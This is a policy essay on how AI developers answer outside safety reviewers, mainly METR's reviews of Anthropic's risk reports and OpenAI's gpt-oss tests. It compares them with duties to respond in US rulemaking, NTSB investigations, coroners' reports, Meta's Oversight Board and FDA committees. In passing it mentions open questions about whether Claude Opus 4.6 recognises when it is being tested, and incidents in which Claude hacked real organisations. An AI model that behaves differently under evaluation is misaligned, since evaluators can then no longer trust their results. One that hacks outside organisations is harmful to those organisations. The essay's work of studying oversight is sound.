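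METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, alongside METR's larger assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's research-automation threshold. The judgement was close, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

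METR also found that the public risk report understated the acceleration compared with the private version. A developer ought to answer that finding in particular, because it concerns whether the public got a fair account. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to METR's work the same day. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he accepted many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions, but did not address this difference, so the response to the finding gets grade 3. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

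### The threshold statement of 10 November

Five days later, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, to tell investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the filing.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| **26 October** | Original S-1 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
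| **2 November** | First amendment | It had missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| **9 November** | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| **10 November** | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, though they look contradictory. The system card is about one model, the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go, and the policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Still, anyone who read only the system card would have misunderstood the company's position. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Thezvi objected to the card because METR had just estimated a near doubling, and Mythos 5.2 was reasonably close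 in capability to the internal model behind that estimate.

METR has some claim to credit for the two amendments, which both moved closer to its view. Its staff had finished their work at Anthropic on 29 October, so the company probably knew the main findings before either amendment. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, thought from reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In the second amendment, Anthropic dropped its statement to investors that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, which would have been awkward to repeat once the report was public.

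But Anthropic had other reasons to act. It holds the underlying data, and McCandlish wrote that it had started the project with METR because it expected progress to keep accelerating. US securities law also makes a company liable for misleading statements in a filing like this one, so Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the passage kept up to date anyway. The stated grounds also differ from METR's finding about the July models, since Anthropic based its determination on expectations and specifically not on what it had observed from current models.

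METR may well have affected the timing and made the old wording harder to defend, but the passages Zinner quotes do not credit it with the decision. The statement shows a changed position that outsiders can't firmly connect to a finding, so it doesn't raise Anthropic's reply to grade 5 on the five-grade scale. The promised report could do that if it explained which of METR's evidence the company accepted.

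The statement is also hard to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a safety researcher who didn't read securities filings could easily have missed the statement.

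The determination matters because Anthropic's policy ties plans to the threshold, including recording critical AI development activity, using AI to look for threats from staff and models, and testing safeguards harder than outside bug hunters do. On 10 November the company was still "evaluating the implications".

### OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

OpenAI gave the most systematic public reply, in August 2025. Its gpt-oss models are *open-weight*, so anyone can download and modify them, and OpenAI can't recall them. To estimate the most harm a malicious user could do, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Before releasing the models, it asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method.

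According to the model card that OpenAI published with the models, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11. These included nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. OpenAI added training data on debugging laboratory protocols, built a new test of that skill and replaced an outdated virology test. It also gave reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations:

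- **Use stronger supporting software for the model in tests of AI research.** OpenAI had tried this on some of the tests and expected little improvement on the rest.
- **Drop a coding test whose set-up differed between models.** OpenAI kept the results and explained the differences.
- **Train the model further to match human scores on a test about laboratory protocols.** OpenAI considered this infeasible, because similar questions are hard to write and the test is too small to split reliably.

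These are grade 4 answers because a reviewer could argue with each of them. She might, for example, ask to see the results of the tests where OpenAI had tried the stronger software. The summary doesn't explain why OpenAI passed over the eight less urgent recommendations.

OpenAI supplied the count, and "acted on" can cover anything from running a new experiment to clarifying a sentence. METR published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up on 23 October, 11 weeks after the release. A second account like this is a useful check when a developer assesses its own responses. The reviewers were also advising on a method, and a company can accept that more easily than a finding that it has misjudged a risk.

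### Critics nobody invited

Developers sometimes answer critics they didn't choose. In autumn 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things that he thought sat badly with Anthropic's claims about safety, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to him in public. In thezvi's summary, Amodei treated them in three groups:

- He called the first four ordinary business that predated his call for the industry to slow down. They included plans for in-house chips, $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on speeding up AI research.
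- He defended weakening the company's safety policy, and writing a separate and looser framework, as necessary for flexibility.
- He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. One was a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked real organisations.

This comes close to grade 4, since Calvin could tell which points Amodei accepted and dispute the rest. Calvin got a clearer public answer than METR did on most of its surviving findings, perhaps because an accusation of hypocrisy spreads faster than a complaint about a questionnaire. The accusation was also quicker to answer, because Amodei could explain a business decision from memory, which would not have been enough to settle whether Opus 4.6 recognises tests.

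The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, reviews companies without being invited. For its AI Safety Index, independent experts grade the leading developers, including Chinese companies that have never published an outside review like METR's. The institute also sends each company a survey about its safety practices.

Companies complete the survey before the experts assign grades, so their answers are evidence for the grading, not replies to criticism. Any reply to a finding would be in what a company publishes after the index comes out. The survey is still useful because every company gets the same questions and any refusal to answer is visible. METR's reviews don't reveal refusals in this way, because a developer that doesn't ask for a review has no need to decline one publicly.

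### The cases together

The grades for silence reflect what was public by early December 2026. A private answer may exist in any of these cases.

| Case | What did the reviewer conclude? | What did the developer change or say? | How long did it take? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's pilot report** (October 2025) | Risk low; 3 significant issues left | Corrected a claim, explained a redaction, changed some training; replied generally to the rest | 10 weeks, all before publication | 5 for the traceable changes, 3 for the rest |
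| **Claude Opus 4.6** (March 2026) | Risk very low but not negligible; evidence weak in places | Revised the report, clearing 8 of 23 issues | 6 days from draft review to revision | 5 for the eight if published, mostly 1 for the rest |
| **Automated research** (May 2026) | Risk very low, but the report didn't show it | Was expected to make two wording changes | Still pending 6 weeks after METR's first list | 5 for the two if published, 1 for the other seven |
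| **Misalignment** (20 October 2026) | Risk low; doubts about the method | No known public reply | – | 1 |
| **Automated research** (5 November 2026) | Risk low in July, but threshold plausibly crossed | General reply; later said it had met the threshold | Same day; 5 days | 3 |
| **OpenAI's gpt-oss tests** (August 2025) | 22 recommendations on method | Acted on 11 and explained 3 refusals | Before release | 5 for 11, 4 for 3, 1 for 8 |
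| **Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic** (autumn 2026) | 9 actions at odds with its safety claims | Accepted 3, defended 6 | – | About 4 |
| **Future of Life Institute index** | Grades for each company | Companies may complete a survey beforehand | – | None, since the survey comes before the findings |

Timing explains much of the pattern. While a review is still a draft, the developer can get a criticism removed by fixing the problem, and the reviewer is waiting for its comments. After publication, a reply draws attention to a criticism that few people may have read, and the developer may have other work. Anthropic, for example, had another report to write within months. A response deadline that starts at publication would add pressure when developers now face the least.

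### Companies that invite review

All five METR reviews cover one company, which asked for them, and OpenAI also chose to consult outsiders. Developers that invite criticism are probably more willing than most to answer it. A law that required every large developer to accept a review would also cover companies with less interest in being reviewed, and their replies could be much less substantive. So this record is a poor guide to how often developers in general would answer.

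If a company that volunteered for review left most of METR's surviving findings without a public answer, reluctant companies are unlikely to do better unprompted. One objection is that METR's published lists are biased towards hard problems, because Anthropic had already fixed many of the easy ones. That is a fair defence of slow progress on detecting whether models recognise tests, but it doesn't excuse the missing sentence about other developers using Claude.

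Anthropic could also have blocked some reviews, since it had a veto over publication in March, May and October 2026. In principle, the public may have seen only the reviews the company found acceptable. Letting the reviewer disclose that a review is under way guards against this and puts almost no burden on the developer. Anthropic let METR do so throughout the two spring reviews, so outsiders would have noticed if either had never come out.

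The kind of finding matters even more than the kind of company. METR agreed each time that the overall risk was low, and in its first three reviews it never rated an issue "critical", its most serious rating, which means the issue would make it reject the main conclusion. In May it wrote that it would probably have rated some issues critical if it had not had evidence from outside the report. No developer has yet had to answer a reviewer it invited who concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. Correcting a survey summary costs a company very little, but accepting that conclusion could mean withdrawing a product that brings in billions of dollars.

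## Duties to answer in other fields and what they achieved

Developers have so far answered reviewers when it suited them, but some public bodies have to answer. For example, US agencies must deal with objections from the industries they regulate, and the US Department of Transportation must reply to accident investigators who think its rules are too weak. Five arrangements, including one that a technology company imposed on itself, show how often a duty to answer produces an answer and how often that answer leads to a change.

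### Public comments on US rules

A US federal agency that wants to make a rule usually has to publish a draft, let anyone comment on it and explain the final version. The Administrative Procedure Act sets out these steps, but the Yale Journal on Regulation points out that the act does not explicitly require agencies to respond to the comments. That duty comes from judges, who can set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions under the act and have long treated failure to address a serious objection as a reason to do so.

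The agency has to answer only *significant* comments, which are roughly those that raise a relevant point and would require a change to the rule if they were right. It doesn't have to reply individually to ten thousand postcards opposing a rule, but it may have to reply carefully to one engineer's letter showing that it misread its own data. It can answer similar comments together. It must respond by the day it issues the final rule, because a court looks at the reasons the agency gave at the time.

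The US Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows how the test works:

1. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its air-quality standards for ozone. Each state then had to submit a plan, which had to keep its pollution from causing problems in states downwind.
2. Years later, the EPA announced that it intended to reject more than 20 of these plans. It proposed a single federal plan for all the states concerned.
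3. The federal plan assumed that all 23 states it covered would adopt tools to reduce emissions.
4. Many of the states then dropped out, after courts put the rejection of their own plans on hold.
5. The remaining states and some industry groups sued. They said the EPA had never explained why its limits still made sense without the others.

The Court blocked the plan in June 2024 while the lawsuit continued, because the EPA had offered no reasoned response to this concern. The EPA could have kept every limit without agreeing with its critics if it had given a sound explanation of why the same limits were appropriate however many states the plan covered.

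The justices disagreed about whether any commenter had actually raised the question. In a dissent quoted by Cooley PubCo (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that commenters had "merely criticized" the EPA for proposing a federal plan before it had finished rejecting the state plans, and that the EPA had answered that criticism. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* criticizes the Court for faulting the agency over "a single oblique reference" in one comment. If Barrett was right, the ruling requires agencies to answer objections they could reasonably have missed.

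An agency that fails to respond to significant comments can lose the whole rule. According to Cooley PubCo, a court threw out the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on share repurchases partly because the commission had not responded to comments. Nobody appears to publish an overall rate at which agencies answer or act on significant comments. It would be hard to calculate, since someone would first have to decide which comments were significant.

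### Accident investigators and the Department of Transportation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and the most significant accidents on railways, roads, water and pipelines. It recommends changes but can't order anyone to make them.

The US Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond formally in writing within 90 days to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board. The secretary must state whether he intends to adopt all of the recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse it, and must give a timetable for anything he adopts and detailed reasons for anything he refuses. The board publishes the recommendation and the response in a free online database. For recommendations about airlines, the secretary must also report to Congress every year on refusals and unfinished work, and explain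 any missed dates in his timetable.

The statute sets no penalty for a late reply, but the US Department of Transportation's *U.S. Department of Transportation Procedures for Handling National Transportation Safety Board Recommendations* (2026), an internal order from July, puts some pressure on the department's agencies. It cuts the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. Each agency must also meet the board's representatives at least quarterly and report serious disagreements to the department's policy office, so that senior officials know about them. This makes it harder for a mid-level office to leave a dispute unresolved for years.

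The order's wording is softer than the statute's in one respect. The statute has the secretary "refuse" a recommendation, while the order has officials "identify barriers that prevent adopting the recommendation". An official who thinks a recommendation is mistaken therefore has to present that objection as a barrier.

Airlines, railways, manufacturers and most other recipients don't fall under this duty, so the board's figures allow a rough comparison between recipients with the duty and those without it. The board classes the outcome of each closed recommendation as acceptable or unacceptable. An outcome is acceptable if the recipient did what the board asked, did more, or found an adequate alternative. The table uses figures from NTSB's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* and *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, and counts the Coast Guard among the other recipients because it belongs to a different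 department.

| Recommendations closed | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Department of Transportation, 2024** | 25 | 8 | 76% |
| **Other recipients, 2024** | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| **Department of Transportation, 2025** | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| **Other recipients, 2025** | 86 | 6 | 93% |

Over the two years, the board accepted the outcome for 79% of closed recommendations to the department, the recipient with the statutory duty to respond, compared with 89% of those to other recipients. But the board tends to ask different things of the two groups. For example, it might ask a railway to retrain its staff, and the department to write a rule for every railway in the country. The figures also exclude open recommendations, including 186 for which the board considered the department's response unacceptable at the end of 2025.

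The gap is smaller in older figures. In NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), the acceptance rate for all recipients was 82.2% in 2008, and the department's rate in the second half of the 2000s was just under 82%. The duty may still have an effect, since the department might have done even worse without it, but there is no sign of a large effect.

Comparing the two groups' reply rates would be a more direct test, but the board doesn't publish them. In 2024 its staff prepared 16 follow-up letters to recipients that had not responded.

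Most of the delay comes after the reply. *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by Congress's investigative office, GAO, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, generally agreed with safety recommendations but was slow to carry them out. According to a GAO summary, the FAA had implemented 64% of the recommendations GAO examined by October 1995. These came from three watchdogs, including the National Transportation Safety Board. The department also missed a separate legal deadline, taking longer than the permitted 60 days to answer Congress on four of GAO's next five reports.

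Journalists found much the same problem three decades later. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues analysed 1,396 recommendations that the NTSB had sent to the FAA since 2000. Nearly a quarter had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. Fifteen of those still open were more than ten years old. In 2016 the NTSB asked the FAA to require flight data recorders and monitoring for charter and other for-hire flights, and it has repeated the request five times. At least 19 people have died in later accidents that led the NTSB to repeat it.

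An agency can also reply promptly but postpone the decision. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB later said that the number of arrivals allowed per hour had contributed to congestion at the airport. According to The Air Current, the FAA replied that it was evaluating the number and would decide on any adjustments after an analysis in 2027. By the summer of 2026 the NTSB was pressing Congress to legislate instead.

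### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

If a coroner in England or Wales investigates a death and finds that similar circumstances could kill someone else, the coroner must report this to whoever may be able to take action. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), the duty comes from a 2009 act. The recipient can be a hospital, a council, a government department or a private company.

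Recipients of a PFD report have 56 days to reply in writing, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, and the Chief Coroner publishes most reports and replies. A reply must say what the recipient will do or explain why it will do nothing. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, notes that recipients can ask for an extension but may not get one.

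The deadline is shorter than the US transport department's and applies to far more organisations, but many replies are missing. In a 2023 study of deaths involving medicines, Harrison France and colleagues could not find 630 (51%) of the 1,245 replies that should have appeared on the judiciary's website between 2013 and 2022. Research on maternal deaths found published replies to well under half of the coroners' reports. Some recipients may have written to the coroner without the reply reaching the website, so these figures show how many replies the public could read but probably overstate how many recipients failed to respond.

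A coroner can't sanction an organisation that doesn't reply, as the law firm Browne Jacobson explains. In 2025 the Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, tried to embarrass organisations into replying instead. She published the names of those that had failed to respond, and the judiciary now updates the list every six months, according to Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026). The 30 June 2026 edition, *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), includes reports sent to a council and to NHS England.

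It is hard to tell from the list whether naming non-responders prompts more replies. According to Hill Dickinson's *The limits of PFD Reports*, coroners issued 713 reports in 2024, up 25% from 569 the year before. The number of missing replies could therefore rise even if a larger share of recipients replied. The list also omits recipients who replied late but before the judiciary compiled it. Browne Jacobson knows of healthcare organisations that have appeared on it by mistake. Anyone who publishes such a list should check each entry with the organisation first, because the threat of being named loses force if people expect mistakes.

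Hill Dickinson adds that some replies are inadequate. The public list doesn't address this, because an organisation can stay off it by sending a short, vague reply before the deadline.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The board began work in 2020. Dawn explains that the board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations about wider policy do not. Meta has promised to respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days. It can decline to follow a recommendation, and no court or regulator enforces its promise to respond.

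Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by December 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). In the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), the board's leaders report "implementation or progress" on 74% of the more than 300 recommendations made since January 2021. They say they count a recommendation as implemented only after Meta provides proof. They also found that in every quarter of 2024 Meta accepted and implemented many more recommendations than it rejected.

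The 74% is less impressive than it looks because it counts progress as well as completion. In the policy and enforcement sections of its appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta classed 13 recommendations as complete, 47 as in progress and 12 as long term, and one more would get no further updates. The appendix covers only recommendations that Meta was still reporting on, so these counts can't replace the 74%, but they show how many recommendations can remain unfinished for months after Meta accepts them.

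In an early table, the Oversight Board graded how fully Meta had answered each recommendation and, separately, whether Meta had shown that it acted on it. This is a good method because a company can get credit for a clear refusal without getting credit for a change.

Meta controls much of the rest of the process. In January 2025, it ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful content without waiting for the Oversight Board's advice. The board later criticised it for acting hastily. Meta had not broken its promise to answer the board's recommendations, because that promise doesn't oblige it to consult the board before changing a policy. Dawn reported in December 2025 that the board admitted to frustrations in its work.

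### Expert votes at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes asks a committee of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve a drug, but it doesn't have to follow the vote. The law requires it to tell those affected, within 90 days of the committee's recommendation, what it has decided and why, or why it hasn't decided. This duty mostly benefits the drug's maker. Citeline's *Advisory Committees* reports that participants at an FDA listening session asked the agency to explain its reasons publicly whenever it departs from a vote.

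The FDA usually agrees with its advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. The agency's action matched the vote 88% of the time. It approved drugs after 97% of positive votes, but withheld a first approval after only 67% of negative ones. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, notes that the FDA rarely called its advisers back before approving a drug they had voted against. An earlier study, also covered by RAPS, found that when the two disagreed, the FDA was usually more cautious than its advisers, so the direction of disagreement may depend on the years and votes counted.

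Agreement this high doesn't prove that the experts influenced the agency, because they look at the same trials as its staff and would often reach the same view without knowing what the staff thought.

The FDA went against its advisers' votes more often in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that the agency did so in three of seven cases, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. With so few cases, there would have been about a 9% chance of three or more disagreements even if the underlying rate had stayed at 16%.

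The fall in the number of meetings matters more, because an agency can avoid having to explain why it ignored a vote by not holding one. The FDA averaged 12 meetings a year from 2021 to 2024, but McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that no panel met on a drug in the nine months before 30 April 2026. Daval and colleagues had already found that the FDA was asking for advice less often.

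Some later votes put the agency in that position. In the summer of 2026, a committee voted 10–3 for Replimune's melanoma treatment, although FDA reviewers had called its main trial "not interpretable". According to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust*, the decision date then passed without word from the agency.

### The five duties side by side

| Arrangement | Who answers whom? | Deadline | What is a sufficient answer? | Penalty for silence | Measured results |
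|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US rulemaking** | A federal agency answers public comments | When it issues the final rule | A reasoned response to each significant point | A court can block or cancel the rule | No overall count |
| **Transport accidents** | The Secretary of Transportation answers the NTSB | 90 days | Adopt, partly adopt or refuse, with a timetable or reasons | None in the statute | 79% of closed recommendations acceptable in 2024–2025, against 89% for others |
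| **Coroners' reports** | Any recipient answers the coroner | 56 days | Planned action, or reasons for none | A place on a public list | 51% of replies missing in the medicines study |
| **Oversight Board** | Meta answers the board | 60 days | A public response, which may decline | None | 74% implemented or in progress |
| **FDA committees** | The FDA answers those affected | 90 days | A decision and its reasons, or why there is none yet | None specific to the vote | Action matched 88% of votes in 2010–2021 |

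The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the arrangements. An NTSB recommendation may require years of rulemaking, while the FDA can follow a positive vote by approving a drug it already planned to approve.

### What answers, publication and penalties add

These records give little reason to expect that requiring recipients to answer will make them agree. In the NTSB figures, which come closest to a test, the recipient with the duty adopted a smaller share of recommendations. A better test would compare similar requests to recipients with and without the duty, but none of these records allows that.

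Compulsory answers more reliably produce reasons, which can be useful even when nothing else changes. Featherston and colleagues searched the FAA's correspondence on recommendations where the NTSB considered the FAA's response unacceptable. The word "cost" appeared in 90 of them, and at least 29 referred to cost-benefit analysis. A former head of the FAA, Randy Babbitt, told them that federal rules must pass such an analysis, whereas the NTSB can recommend whatever it likes. Because the FAA had to answer, anyone who wants the recommendations adopted knows that they need better evidence on costs or a change in the law.

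Publication let people outside the process find this out. Journalists could make their count from the NTSB's database, and researchers could measure missing replies to coroners because the judiciary publishes reports and responses. Coroners have little time to check whether 713 reports led to anything, but publication lets researchers and bereaved families follow up on the ones that matter to them.

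But publication alone doesn't seem to be enough. Coroners' reports were already public when researchers found so many replies missing, and the Chief Coroner still felt the need to publish a separate list of names. Meta answers without a legal penalty, perhaps because a single well-known board is asking the company that created it. An obscure contractor that gets one letter from a coroner has less reputation to protect.

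A real penalty probably does the most to prevent comments from going unanswered. An agency that ignores a significant comment can lose years of work in court, so its lawyers have a strong reason to look for comments it missed. The drawback is that the agency may write hundreds of pages, nearly all of them for a judge rather than for the people who commented. A court's penalty for a missing explanation also need not change the outcome, because the agency can usually write the explanation and issue the same rule again.

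The NTSB also follows up on the responses it gets. It decides whether each one is acceptable and keeps the recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up, which usually takes several years. The recipient of a recommendation therefore gains less from sending a polite but empty reply to the NTSB than from sending one to a coroner.

### Whether answering comments slows rulemaking

Legal scholars call this complaint *ossification*. Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, set out the argument in an influential 1992 article. Because a court can throw out a rule over one weak answer, agencies spend years preparing for every possible objection. Some issue informal guidance instead of rules, or leave outdated rules in place because replacing them is too much work.

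The best-known attempts to measure the effect have found less of it than one might expect, though the argument is plausible. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee published two of them. In 2010 they examined federal rules from the 1980s to the 2000s and found that procedural requirements did not greatly interfere with agencies' ability to act, or in most cases to act reasonably quickly. In 2012 they examined the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990, a period in which courts became much more demanding, and judged the evidence for serious or widespread ossification to be mixed and fairly weak.

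These studies count only rules that agencies worked on, and an agency that decided a rule wasn't worth the trouble may have left no record. An average over all rules can also hide long delays to the few controversial ones, which attract the most comments. So there is good evidence that answering comments hasn't brought rulemaking to a halt, but weaker evidence that it doesn't delay some important rules.

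People also blame comments for delays that have other causes. When Babbitt told Featherston and colleagues that "sometimes those protections slow you down", he was talking about cost-benefit analysis and review by the White House budget office, which an agency can face however quickly it answers comments.

Answering takes staff time. Meta and the Oversight Board agreed to reports every six months instead of every quarter, partly so that employees with limited time could work on the recommendations instead of writing reports. The first answer should still come quickly, but this example suggests that progress reports can be less frequent.

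Failing to answer can also cause delay. The EPA could have answered the question about departing states in a few pages. The Supreme Court thought the agency hadn't answered it, so the EPA couldn't enforce its finished plan while the case went on.

The burden would be much smaller for an AI developer than for most agencies. A controversial rule can attract thousands of comments, while METR's published reviews of Anthropic's reports have left 7 to 15 issues each where METR counted them. Explaining a decision on each issue might take a few people a week, although running a new experiment would take longer.

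### Where the comparison with AI developers breaks down

Most of these duties fall on public bodies, which already owe the public reasons for what they do. Congress can summon the Secretary of Transportation, control the department's budget and read its replies to the NTSB. A private developer must consider its investors and competitors, and can often reasonably claim that part of an honest answer is a trade secret.

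The law can still require private companies to respond. In 2022, after an inquest into the death of a 14-year-old girl who had seen material about self-harm online, a coroner sent a report to Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. They had 56 days to respond, the same deadline as any other recipient. Coroners write these reports after a death, once an inquest has established much of what happened, and the NTSB usually has wreckage to examine. But an AI reviewer often warns about something that hasn't happened yet, which makes a recommendation easier to reject in good faith and harder to prove right.

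The courts' penalty would also work differently for AI developers. When a judge blocks a rule because the agency didn't answer a comment, the old rules stay in force and the agency has to wait for the change it wanted. But a developer that ignores a finding about a model it has already released keeps the model on the market and keeps earning money from it. If the duty to answer comments were copied without changing what happens in the meantime, a developer that didn't respond would still get what it wanted.

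Reviewers of AI developers are also in a weaker position than the NTSB, which can call the department's response unacceptable 186 times and still investigate the next crash because Congress gave it that job. METR needs Anthropic's permission to see the company's next model. A body that receives advice and also decides how often to ask for it can go a long time without asking, as the FDA did between drug panels.

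The Oversight Board is probably the closest parallel, since it deals with one technology company that chose to be answerable. But Meta can adopt most of the board's recommendations by rewriting a policy or giving users a clearer notice, and it has rarely had to consider one that would mean taking a major product off the market.

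## Drafting a duty to answer reviewers and the public

An AI developer can ignore a reviewer and keep selling its model, so a duty to respond has to put some pressure on the developer without giving reviewers control over the company. A legislator drafting this duty, or a company adding it to its own policy, has nine choices to make.

| Choice | Light version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A review that the developer commissioned | Every risk report, and every review of it |
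| **Findings covered** | Those the developer considers important | Those the reviewer marks as able to change the conclusion |
| **Deadline** | 90 days after publication | 30 days after the developer gets the review, and before release |
| **Permitted answers** | Any written reply | Accept, accept in part, reject with reasons, or defer once to a date |
| **Signature** | The company | The executive who decided to go ahead |
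| **Publication** | The developer's summary | Each finding in the reviewer's words, beside the answer |
| **Confidential points** | A note that the answer is confidential | The decision in public, and the full answer to the reviewer |
| **Judge of adequacy** | Readers | Someone who wrote neither the review nor the answer |
| **Silence or falsehood** | A public list of unanswered findings | The developer can't rely on the disputed claim; fines for deliberate falsehoods |

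### When the duty applies

It is easier to start with the light trigger, because the developer has already agreed to the review and given the reviewer access. But a developer could then avoid answering by commissioning fewer reviews, much as the FDA has fewer votes to explain when it holds fewer meetings. If the duty covers every risk report, a developer without a reviewer still has to answer the public.

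Developers may object that they will share fewer drafts if every criticism becomes a public obligation. That would be a loss, since Anthropic fixed many problems while METR's reviews were still in draft. The duty should therefore cover only the final review. Companies are already protective of their drafts. METR (2025) removed a reference to an earlier version of OpenAI's paper from its account of the gpt-oss review at the company's request. Under this rule, a developer would gain little by withholding its drafts, because a problem it could have fixed privately would appear in the final review.

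### Which findings need an answer

A finding is *material* if, assuming the reviewer is right, it could change the stated level of risk or a decision that depends on that level. If the duty instead covered only findings that would overturn the main conclusion, Anthropic would have owed no answers to METR's first three reviews. The definition should also cover a finding that a conclusion is probably true but poorly supported, which is what METR found in May 2026.

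If the developer decides which findings are material, it can label the awkward ones minor, but a reviewer given that decision can mark every finding as material to be safe. A simple check on the reviewer is to require a sentence for each material finding explaining how it would change the conclusion. She should also be able to group small findings that matter only together.

A developer can exclude hard findings from a review by narrowing its scope in advance. OpenAI told METR that recommendations were in scope only if the company could carry them out within 14 business days. That was reasonable for quick advice before a release, but under a duty to respond, the same limit would exclude the problems that take longest to fix. A developer that needs more time should defer its answer rather than narrow the scope.

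### The deadline

Allowing 90 days for a reply gives a developer time to run new experiments, but it may have published its next risk report by then. Under Anthropic's timetable, a reply sent 30 days after a compulsory review could arrive 67 days after the board received the risk report. If the company were on its shortest reporting cycle, that would be about three weeks before the next report.

A month's delay could be expensive if a rival is about to release a similar model. But a developer shouldn't need a month just to write its reasons, given that Anthropic revised its whole report on Claude Opus 4.6 in six days. A slow reviewer shouldn't be able to hold up a release, so the pre-release deadline should apply only if the developer received the final review at least 30 days before the planned release date. A developer that gives the reviewer its evidence late should lose this exemption.

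### Four permitted answers

Each kind of answer needs different contents:

- A developer that accepts a finding states what will change, in which document or safeguard, and by when.
- One that accepts a finding in part also identifies the part it refuses and explains why.
- One that rejects a finding gives a reason specific enough for the reviewer to dispute.
- One that defers gives a date, explains what it has to find out first, and describes the precaution it will take until then.

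A light rule would let the developer defer without limit, which is fair when the science is unsettled. But a recommendation can stay "under evaluation" for years, so the strict rule allows only one deferral per finding. After that, the developer must choose one of the other three answers, even if the honest one is "we reject this for now because nobody can measure it".

A duty to respond doesn't give reviewers a veto, though some developers will say it does. A company could reject every finding with reasons and release the model the next day. The duty would become a veto only if someone had to approve the answers before release. Developers would still feel some pressure, since rejecting a respected reviewer's finding in public is uncomfortable, but a company with good reasons should be able to tolerate that.

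### Signatures and legal risk

Signing a response as "the company" protects junior staff, who shouldn't be blamed for a decision they didn't make. Requiring a signature from someone with the power to change the decision protects them too, and it makes sure that person has read the criticism. At Anthropic, the signer would be the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Lawyers will worry about signed answers, with some reason. A plaintiff could quote "we accept this finding" as proof that the company knew its model was unsafe, and investors could sue over an answer that turned out to be wrong. Lawyers will therefore probably make the answers so guarded that they are useless.

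The law could reduce this risk by providing that a good-faith answer is not an admission of fault and that an honest mistake in it brings no penalty. The protection should cover only the answer, so that people harmed by a model could still use the underlying facts in court. A company's own policy can't provide this protection, so voluntary answers will probably stay more cautious than answers under a well-drafted law.

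### What the public sees

A summary is quicker to write and reveals fewer secrets, but it leaves the developer to describe both the criticism and its own response. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the recommendation to clarify the company's criteria for rating a model's danger as one that OpenAI had implemented. METR, which had made the recommendation, judged that OpenAI had only partly addressed it. When METR raised it again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but didn't share them. Readers could discover the disagreement only because METR published its own account, under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval.

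The strict version prevents this by requiring the finding to be printed in the reviewer's words, with the answer beside it. The reviewer can then add a short reply of about 100 words. The exchange should end there, or the side with more staff will get the last word.

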